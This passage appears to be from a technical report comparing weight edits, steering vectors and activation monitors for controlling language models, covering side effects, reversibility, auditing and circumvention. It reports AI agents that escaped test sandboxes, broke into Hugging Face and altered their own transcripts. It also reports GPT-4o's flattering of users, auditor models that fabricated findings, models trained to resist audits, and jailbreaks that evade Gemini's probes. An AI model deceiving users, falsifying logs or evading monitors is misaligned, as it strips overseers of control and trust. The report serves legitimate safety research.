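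A gate should keep steering from affecting requests unrelated to the target behavior. Siu and colleagues tested this by adding CAST's prompt check to their steering methods. For refusal, the gate preserved the effect of the strongest vectors while reducing entanglement to about the level of milder ones. It worked less well for bias, because the test prompts resembled the ordinary prompts used for calibration and the gate activated too often. In Llama 3.1 8B, gated steering to reduce statements that contradict a supplied text still made the model more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

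The harmless requests most at risk are those that resemble harmful ones. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected 50 harmful requests that each model had actually answered. For each one, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, five harmless prompts with the same structure and five harmless prompts with the same alarming words. The researchers then used steering to make the models refuse, either always on or gated by CAST. Each cell gives the results for no steering, always-on steering and CAST, in that order:

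| Model | Harmful requests refused | Similar harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 / 95.6 / 82.5% | 98.6 / 66.8 / 82.4% | 66.5 / 45.7 / 63.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 89.9 / 67.5% | 99.2 / 63.2 / 91.4% | 62.0 / 40.4 / 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 88.4 / 81.5% | 97.1 / 47.8 / 70.8% | 68.3 / 62.1 / 68.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 87.1 / 58.5% | 98.8 / 28.4 / 76.8% | 58.4 / 41.2 / 57.9% |

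The gate helped in every model, but in Llama and Gemma it left a large side effect that barely showed in MMLU scores. Llama's MMLU score fell by 0.07 points, while its answer rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell by 26.3 points. In Gemma, the drops were 0.52 and 22.0 points. MMLU questions rarely resemble requests for weapons or malware, so the gate probably seldom activated on them. A chemistry teacher or a security engineer would notice the lower answer rate much sooner than the average user.

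Gating makes side effects rarer and concentrates them on certain requests. They are no milder on those requests, because CAST still applies the full steering vector when its condition is met.

A weight edit can include a similar condition. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair refusals in medical, legal and financial models with

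ΔW = α r rᵀ Π W

where r is the refusal direction of the model before fine-tuning. The matrix Π keeps only the part of W's output that lies in the directions most active on harmful prompts. For an output h, the edit adds α(r·Πh) times r, so it pushes harder when more of the output lies in those directions.

Chhabra and colleagues report a negligible change in refusals of harmless requests. But they build Π from harmful prompts alone, and the formula doesn't exclude directions that are just as active in harmless text. Testing is therefore needed to establish whether the edit changes how the model responds to harmless requests.

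A better gate can reduce refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones but still lower performance on other tasks. Canesse and colleagues also tested AlphaSteer, which learns how strongly to steer each input under a constraint meant to protect ordinary use. In all four models, it refused more of the harmful requests than CAST and answered more of the similar harmless ones. It also lowered MMLU scores more than CAST in all four, by about 10 points in Mistral and Gemma. Which method a developer would choose therefore depends on whether they look at MMLU or at the similar requests.

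## How easily each change can be undone and how long it lasts

A developer who discovers a side effect after release will want the old model back. People usually call steering reversible and weight editing permanent, but the word "reversible" blurs three questions:

- Can the operator restore the old model exactly?
- How long does that take?
- Does the change survive if someone else trains the model further?

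A weight edit that is slow to undo may still not last. A company that saved its model's original weights can restore them exactly, but this may take a day. A customer's fine-tuning can cancel the edit's effect by accident, without restoring the original weights.

### Restoring the old model exactly

The simplest way to undo a weight edit is to keep a copy of the original file and restore it. To save space, the developer can instead store only the difference ΔW and subtract it later. For a rank-one edit, ΔW can be stored as two vectors per edited matrix.

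Undoing a weight edit by subtracting it can leave rounding errors, because model files store each weight with limited precision. If a file keeps three significant digits, adding 1 to a weight of 0.0123 gives 1.0123, which the file stores as 1.01. Subtracting 1 then gives 0.01 instead of 0.0123. Saving the original values of the changed weights avoids this problem. For Syed's edit of 1,398 weights, they would take up about 3 kilobytes.

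Without any saved values, the developer can only approximate the old model. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to undo rank-one edits to single facts using only the edited model. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces of decreasing size. The researchers expected the edit to dominate the largest pieces, so they deleted up to 15 of them. At the best setting, the model's next token matched the original model's for 94% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

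With 15 pieces deleted, Llama 3 still gave the edited answer for only 6% of the facts and gave the original answer for 80%, so removing the false answer was easier than recovering the true one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single learned mask over the weights can reverse many factual edits, because the edits suppress the original facts without erasing them.

Setting the steering strength α to zero undoes steering for any new conversation. A conversation already under way still contains the replies the steered model wrote, and they remain part of the context for the model's next answer.

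For conditional intervention, the developer can restore the old threshold or turn the intervention off. If the detector has changed, returning to the earlier behavior also requires the old detector. For example, when Anthropic retrained its biology classifier for Fable 5, going back would have required both the old classifier and the old threshold.

### Copies that the developer doesn't control

A developer cannot undo any of these changes in a copy of an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded, because it controls only its own computers. It can publish a corrected version, but each holder decides whether to switch. Holders who use a steering vector or monitor supplied with the weights also keep the old vector or threshold until they choose to update. Being able to reverse steering quickly is therefore mainly an advantage for companies that host their own models.

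OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include an example of each situation. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so people could no longer select it there. In August 2025, it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for people to run on their own hardware. OpenAI can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, even if it stops distributing the models.

### What later training did to a brevity edit

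People who download a model often train it further, and some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models too. Glass and colleagues tested whether steering folded into the weights survives such training. They took the five edited models described earlier and trained all the weights in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used about 262,000 example answers from the public OpenOrca dataset. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own answers, and training favored those that a separate reward model scored highly. The researchers did not design either method to undo the edit.

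The table gives the average length of the answers in tokens, always with a request for a very brief summary in the prompt. The last two columns show how much of the shortening survived, calculated as

share kept = (length before edit − length after training) / (length before edit − length after edit)

| Model | Before edit | After edit | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Share kept, fine-tuning | Share kept, reinforcement learning |
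|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 118% | 109% |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 122% | 102% |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 29% | 113% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | −3% | 96% |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 | 73% | 103% |

The average answer length after fine-tuning, 68.6 tokens, isn't representative of any of the models. All three Llama models kept the full effect or gave even shorter answers, while SOLAR's answers returned to their original length. Qwen lost most of the effect, but its answers were so short to begin with that the loss was only about 10 tokens.

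Some of these changes may come from the training rather than the edit. Glass and colleagues checked this for reinforcement learning by training the unedited models the same way. The unedited models' answers shortened from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens, compared with 59.4 for the edited models, so the edit still accounted for most of the brevity. The researchers report no such check on answer length after supervised fine-tuning, so training on OpenOrca may have made the Llama models briefer, or SOLAR wordier, even without the edit.

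The results also don't show that reinforcement learning preserves edits better than supervised fine-tuning does. The two used different data, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing them. Their edits to the model's refusal behavior lasted through reinforcement learning but partly lost their effect under supervised fine-tuning, whose data included a small share of refusals.

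### The behavior can return while the edit stays

When an edited behavior reverts, the obvious explanation is that training has put the weights back. Glass and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly the edited matrices write along the steering direction d at each stage:

recovery = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

Training after an edit reversed an average of 0.4% of the edit's change in strength across 20 runs, which covered five models, two edits and two kinds of training. If an edit had raised the strength from 10 to 15, for example, a 0.4% reversal would lower it to 14.98. Training reversed no more than 2% in any run. SOLAR's answers returned to full length even though training had reversed at most 0.1% of its brevity edit.

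The overall strength could stay the same while individual weights moved back toward their old values, so the researchers also calculated how much of the edit the training had canceled. It was at most 0.79% in any run. Training changed the weights along d nearly three times as much as along a random direction, but that change was mostly unrelated to the edit.

The change along d averaged only 1.2% of the original matrices' strength in that direction, which is far too small to reverse the direction's complete removal, even if all of it had counteracted the edit. Ordinary training makes small changes throughout the network, and together these can restore a behavior while the edited matrices stay almost the same. Glass and colleagues did not trace which changes were responsible.

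A developer therefore needs to test the behavior again after each round of training, because an edit can stop working while still present in the weights. Each model also needs its own test, since SOLAR and the Llama models gave opposite results under the same procedure. Glass and colleagues recommend that publishers of open weights encourage their users to retest. They suspect that reapplying the same edit may not help, because the restored behavior may no longer depend on the old direction, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test LoRA, which is more common than training all the weights and may disturb an edit less.

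Later training can also undo factual edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training. In Llama 2 7B, 1,000 edits made with AlphaEdit had a success rate of 93% at first, 50% after LoRA and 24% after full fine-tuning. In GPT-J, the success rate of 1,000 edits made with MEMIT fell only from 99.1% to 98.7% after full fine-tuning. Training only the layers that the edits had not touched removed more edits than training every layer, even though the edited weights stayed the same.

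### Vectors and monitors also go out of date

Training can't overwrite a steering vector kept outside the weights, but the vector may stop working well on the retrained model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) applied steering vectors that improved one model's mathematics to related models of the same size, such as the general, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. The vectors still helped in most cases. If a vector stops working, the developer can compute a new one from the same contrasting examples, which is why Glass and colleagues prefer run-time steering where the serving software allows it.

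Monitors seem to be more fragile. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, updated the models in 12 ways and tested the unchanged probes again. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases after compression, 43% after LoRA fine-tuning and 54% after LoRA fine-tuning of a compressed model. In about one in seven of the fine-tuned cases, AUC dropped below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

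Across all the updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Even a small fall in AUC can come with a serious loss of detection. The median fall for the harmfulness probes was 0.024, but at a false alarm rate of 1%, the share of harmful prompts that the median probe caught fell by 10 percentage points. A company that fine-tunes its model without updating the monitor could lose that much protection.

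A developer who still has the old model can repair the probe easily. Duan ran the same unlabeled prompts through both versions and fitted a matrix that maps the new activations onto the old ones, so that the old probe could work on them. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though the standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes a probe that needs less repair. It uses the angles between an activation and the activations of a few hundred reference examples, which the developer reruns through each new version. This probe held up better than standard probes after updates.

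### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a well-documented case of undoing a behavior change in a commercial model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

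OpenAI watched early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

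Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the system prompt from before and after the change. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new prompt told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison notes that OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem. The new prompt was a temporary workaround while the company replaced the model.

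OpenAI traced the fault to the update's training, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The fault got through because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

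### Would a run-time switch have helped?

If OpenAI had kept the old weights and added the new personality with a steering vector, setting the vector's strength to zero would have restored the old behavior exactly, probably much faster than the 24 hours the rollback took. OpenAI could also have kept the update's other improvements, such as better handling of memory, which it had to withdraw along with the flattery.

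However, OpenAI took no action for roughly the first three of the five days between the first release and the end of the rollback, and a switch would not have shortened that delay. The company also already had a run-time control, the system prompt, which it used on Sunday night to reduce much of the harm. A vector for subtracting sycophancy could have done the same, but only if someone had built and tested it beforehand, which seems unlikely because the company had no launch test for sycophancy.

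Even when each change has its own switch, the cause of a problem may not be obvious. If five changes are harmless alone but harmful in some combination, there are 32 possible settings to consider. Turning everything off is quick, but it may take much longer to find out which changes are safe to turn back on.

Earlier detection would probably have helped more. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content after the company updated another model, o4-mini, to improve the length of its answers. OpenAI began rolling back the update less than a week after its release. A similar monitor for sycophancy might have caught the GPT-4o problem sooner, if it still worked on the updated model.

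Later faults in run-time settings also lasted for days or weeks, even though such settings are easy to reverse. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on April 20. OpenAI accidentally lowered the setting for extended thinking in GPT-5.2 on January 10, 2026, and did not restore it until February 4.

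## What an auditor can inspect and verify

A record of settings would show that OpenAI lowered GPT-5.2's extended thinking on January 10, but it wouldn't show whether the answers got worse. An auditor who checks a changed model may want four different things:

- **Proof of the change:** which change is in place, and whether it matches the developer's description.
- **A record of action:** when the change affected an answer, and how strongly.
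- **An explanation:** what the change does inside the model.
- **Evidence of effect:** whether the model now behaves as intended.

| | Weight edit | Steering vector | Conditional intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the change | Compare the files from before and after | Compare the vector, its settings and its code | Also compare the detector and threshold |
| Record of action | None by default | Available if the code keeps one | Lists each firing but no misses |
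| Explanation | Hard after ordinary fine-tuning | A label, which may mislead | Readable if the rules are written out |
| Evidence of effect | Test the edited model | Test at the exact strength in use | Test the detector and the intervention together |

### Proving that a change is in place

Weight edits are the easiest to prove. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, and changing one weight produces a completely different fingerprint. Matching fingerprints mean the files are almost certainly identical. If the fingerprints differ, an auditor with both files can subtract one from the other and list every changed number. For a small edit such as Syed's, the list is short, and for an edit to chosen components, such as Steer2Edit's, the auditor can see which heads and neurons changed. After full fine-tuning, the list contains billions of tiny differences, from which the auditor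 can tell that the weights changed but very little else.

A hash identifies a model file, but it doesn't show whether the company is using that file to serve customers. The company could give an auditor one model and serve another. To rule this out, the auditor needs access to the servers, or hardware that certifies which software it has loaded.

A steering vector is small enough to inspect in full, but it doesn't determine the behavior by itself. The auditor also needs the layer, the strength, the choice of tokens and the code that applies the vector. Reversing the sign made Llama 2 give opposite replies about an all-dessert diet. A developer could switch from adding a vector to subtracting it without changing the hash of the weights or of the vector, so the settings need a hash too.

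### What a log leaves out

A monitor's log records every firing but not the harmful requests that the monitor missed. In the earlier example of a million requests, the five harmful ones that the monitor missed would be among 990,000 unflagged requests. An auditor who read 10,000 of those at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. Planting known harmful requests and counting how many the monitor catches takes much less work, although it tests the monitor only on the kinds of request that the auditor thinks to plant.

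An empty log may also mean that nobody switched the monitor on. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

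The investigators had to work mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, some of which were unreliable. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated on site, reported that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. It found successful alterations, all of them small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out better ones it had missed. A log is therefore stronger evidence if the model can't write to it.

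### Finding a hidden behavior in the weights

A list of changed weights is more useful to an auditor who can tell what the changed parts do. The J-lens is a tool that shows which words a feed-forward neuron's fixed output vector makes the model more likely to produce. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The paper reports that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

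In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Fine-tuning seems to reuse neurons that already had a function, so the comparison can give clues about what the model has learned.

They tested this on 68 LoRA add-ons, of which 58 produced a hidden behavior and 10 were clean. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor and examined each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools:

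| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main directions that fine-tuning had changed | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One model would bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behavior never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts.

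Steering accounted for 21 of the 35 points gained and the neurons for 14, so auditors can also use a method that developers use to control a model. The percentages cover only models that had something to find, so they don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly report a problem in a clean model. The researchers also knew every answer in advance, and Opus 5.5 graded the audits by comparing them with descriptions of the training, which nobody has in a real audit.

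### Unlearned, or only hidden

Some developers use fine-tuning to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning, and then check the result with a multiple-choice exam. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge. The exam was WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 questions. Some models scored close to 25%, about what random guessing among four answers would give.

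The researchers then dropped the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The methods hid the knowledge in different ways. Some acted like a backdoor triggered by text about cybersecurity, disrupting the model's computation whenever it appeared. These included the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam. With others, the model seemed to reach the answer partway through its layers and then suppress it near the end. These methods had made certain neurons that respond to all kinds of text 3 to 50 times more active, and in one case hundreds of times more active.

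The most convincing evidence comes from two methods, K-FADE and CUT, which shifted the activations for cybersecurity questions in a single direction. Removing that direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing one direction can't add hundreds of technical facts to a model, so the weights must still have contained most of them.

Other researchers, using different methods, have also recovered facts that models were supposed to have forgotten. 新智元 describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. The models then recovered 88% of their former accuracy on other facts that can't be deduced from the first set. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft and UMass recovered supposedly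 forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of their tests.

An auditor of these models could have used a hash to confirm that the developer had applied unlearning, and an exam to confirm that the score had fallen, but neither check would have shown that the knowledge was gone. Suppression may be enough if a company promises only that its hosted model won't give dangerous answers, but if it promises deletion, the auditor has to look for the knowledge in some way other than the exam.

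### What a steering vector's label leaves open

A steering vector comes with a label, such as "honesty", which makes it seem easier to explain than thousands of changed weights. The label is informative only if the direction has a fixed meaning, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests. Hewitt tests two claims that usually go with the hypothesis, that a larger multiple of a direction means more of the same feature and that adding two directions combines their features.

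In the experiments described earlier, one vector steered toward four different tasks at four strengths, and the sum of two vectors steered toward an unrelated task. If a developer raises the strength of a vector like the first after an audit, the vector's hash and label stay the same, but the model's behavior may be completely different. An audit therefore has to cover the strength in use and any other vectors that the developer adds at the same time.

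One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave oddly, while a difference of averages comes from the model's ordinary activity and may behave less oddly. Hewitt replies that averages in a space of thousands of dimensions are odd too. Hewitt invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that someone may succeed.

Good evidence also supports the hypothesis that features are directions. Hewitt acknowledges that adding vectors and training linear probes both work well. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which would be surprising if directions had no stable meaning. A direction is therefore a reasonable first guess about what a vector does. The hypothesis has a weak form, that some features are directions, and a strong form, that all of them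 are. Hewitt's results are compatible with the weak form, but an auditor can't approve an untested vector on that basis.

A vector's label can also be right about one behavior and wrong about a closely related one. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering to four open-weight models during questionnaires about risk and during tasks that involved taking risks. Largely separate directions controlled the models' questionnaire answers and their behavior in the tasks. A "caution" vector built from questionnaires might therefore make a model describe itself as careful without making it act carefully, and an auditor who relied on the questionnaire would approve it.

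### GAVEL: monitoring rules that people can read

An ordinary probe gives a score for a broad category such as hate speech, without a reason. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, divide the job between a detector, which recognizes 23 narrow elements such as making a threat or discussing tax, and written rules that combine them. Slightly simplified, the rule against phishing (messages that trick people into giving up information or clicking a harmful link) is:

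refuse if creating_content AND (click OR grant OR personal_information)

The rule fires if the model is writing something for the user that contains an instruction to click or a request to grant something, or that involves personal information. The system can then stop the model, substitute a prepared reply or steer the activations.

To build the detector, the researchers used 300 short texts for each element. They told the model to think about the element while revising each text, recorded the outputs of its attention blocks, and trained a small network to recognize the element from those outputs. In use, the network gives each token a probability for every element, and the rules check which elements have appeared so far, usually anywhere in the conversation. When a rule fires, an auditor can see which rule fired and which tokens triggered it.

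Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL with Mistral 7B on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each kind they used 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones left alone:

| Detector | AUC | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
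| GAVEL | 0.99 | 96% | Under 1% |
| Classifier trained on whole categories of misuse | 0.97 | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, which reads the text | 0.87 | 93% | 3% |
| CAST | 0.68 | 59% | 60% |

Judging by its figures, GAVEL caught about 92% of the harmful conversations. The classifier is the most useful comparison because it also reads activations but has no rules. GAVEL's main advantage over it is fewer false alarms.

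That advantage is less certain outside these tests. GAVEL's false alarm rates were 0.8% and 8.8% on ordinary conversations from two public datasets. The higher rate is odd, since these conversations weren't chosen to resemble misuse. One possible cause is that the rules cover the whole conversation, so a user who asks for a cover letter and later asks which button to click in a menu could satisfy the phishing rule. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the misuse conversations, so the detector may do worse on messages from real criminals.

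Written rules let an auditor find faults without running the model. GAVEL's rule for tax scams requires a threat, so it doesn't cover a fraud that promises a refund. Its election rule fires whenever the model creates content about electoral politics, which would include a neutral guide to voting. The auditor should also check the rule that the software runs. In the GAVEL paper, the readable phishing rule refers to granting something, while its logical formula uses a different element, which covers providing or giving something. This mismatch is probably a slip, but in a deployed system it would change which messages the monitor caught.

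### Whether readable parts add up to a verified system

GAVEL's rules are exact, but they depend on a neural network detector that makes errors. "Threaten" is a label on one of the detector's outputs, much as "honesty" is a label on a steering vector. The auditor still has to test whether that output responds to threats and nothing else.

A short description of a neuron can identify the neuron's subject very well and still miss about a quarter of what the neuron contributes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire had AI agents describe neurons in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. Predicting the neuron's activity token by token was harder. When the researchers replaced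 strong activations with these predictions, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

The missing part may not matter much in ordinary text. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But auditors look for rare behaviors, which have almost no effect on that average.

A complete description of every neuron would still not verify the model, because verification means showing that the whole system behaves acceptably on every input it may receive. That behavior depends on how hundreds of thousands of parts act together. Even for a single vector, forecasts of side effects miss many of the largest ones.

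Fluent explanations of whole activations may also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. This training explicitly rewards accurate reconstruction but not faithful description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

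Used this way, a readable explanation gives an auditor something to investigate, and it can expose a fault without proving that there are no others. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in this direction. It used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work, and now concentrates on nearer-term uses such as catching misbehavior and tracing its causes (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

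### Auditing without the weights

An auditor who can only send requests to a model can't hash its weights, read its neurons or inspect its steering code. The auditor also can't tell from the outputs which method the company used, because a weight edit and a steering rule can produce identical answers.

The auditor can still measure behavior. If 3,000 independent test prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate for prompts of that kind is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This result doesn't cover other kinds of prompt, such as ones set in 2027. If the company keeps the old version available, the auditor can also measure side effects by running the same prompts on both versions. The auditor can use planted requests to test a monitor that announces its interventions, as Fable 5's classifiers do, but a hidden intervention is hard to distinguish from a weak answer. The auditor can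 also run a version of the unlearning test if the company's interface reports the probability of an answer that the auditor supplies.

AI auditors can run far more of these conversations than people can, but they need careful training. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for hidden behaviors by talking to other models. With simple rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. The researchers then had a judge compare pairs of investigations and added models with no hidden behaviors. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms.

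Such auditors have a much harder time with models trained to resist them. AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviors according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, includes some of these resistant models. Rosu and Wang note that production auditing systems largely failed on the resistant models.

A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

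Auditors aren't guaranteed permission even to send prompts to a model. METR couldn't query the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. A company can give auditors much more access without handing over its weights. It could keep the model available, run the auditor's tests on its own servers, including tests of activations, and publish a hash of the weights, settings and monitor before the tests. An inspector with access to the servers could later use the hash to confirm that the company had tested the same system it deployed.

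## How well each method resists circumvention

A safeguard that passes an audit may still fail against someone trying to circumvent it. How hard it is to get around a safeguard depends mostly on the person's access to the model. Most people can only send prompts. Some can also fine-tune the model through its provider, which keeps the weights on its own servers. Anyone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can run and change the model however they like.

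| Access | Weight edit | Steering vector | External monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Stays in place, though some prompts get past it | Stays in place, though some prompts get past it | Stays in place, and the operator can update it |
| Fine-tuning through a provider | Further training can remove it | Stays in place but may lose its effect | Stays in place, but a probe may need recalibrating |
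| Holding the weights | Comes with the model, but further training can remove it | The holder can leave it out | The holder can leave it out |

### Prompts against a hosted model

Most of the evidence on weight edits and steering comes from attacks that researchers had collected beforehand. The results for Steer2Edit and activation capping, for example, both come from fixed sets of jailbreaks. Real attackers learn which attempts fail and try something else, so tests with fixed attacks probably overstate how well a safeguard would work in practice.

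Companies have tested monitors more severely than weight edits or steering vectors, by paying people to try to break them (red-teaming). The evidence for monitors is therefore stronger, but it doesn't show that the other two methods would do worse in the same test.

### Gemini's probes and cascade

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe research at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in Gemini. Their probes check prompts for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. The simplest one takes each token's activation x_j from a middle layer, measures how far it extends along a learned direction w, and averages the results over all n tokens:

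score = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

This costs almost nothing because Gemini has already computed the activations.

Averaging the token scores works badly on long inputs. Suppose ten tokens of a request score 5 and all the others score −1. In a 20-token prompt the average is 2, but in a 1,000-token prompt it is −0.94, and a monitor with a threshold of zero misses the request. The researchers' preferred probe instead passes the activations through a small network, computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, and keeps the highest.

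They tested the probes on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, as well as on shorter ones. The table gives error rates for two probes and for two Gemini models that read the prompt as text:

| Monitor | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
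| Preferred probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The new design largely fixed the problem with long inputs, even though the researchers trained it only on short ones. Training another probe on long inputs cost 22 times as much. The new design helped much less with attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had newly disguised, missing more than two in five of them.

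The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, so the researchers combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds:

- If the score is at or below τ₁, allow the request.
- If it is between τ₁ and τ₂, let a language model decide.
- If it is at or above τ₂, flag the request.

Kramár and colleagues compared the systems using a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The preferred probe scored 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0%. Combining them, with 8% of requests sent to Flash, gave a lower error than either alone, and the researchers report that a cascade of this kind can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The saving is well established, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap.

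This measure also makes the monitors look safer than they are, because a probe can score 2.6% while missing 42.5% of the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

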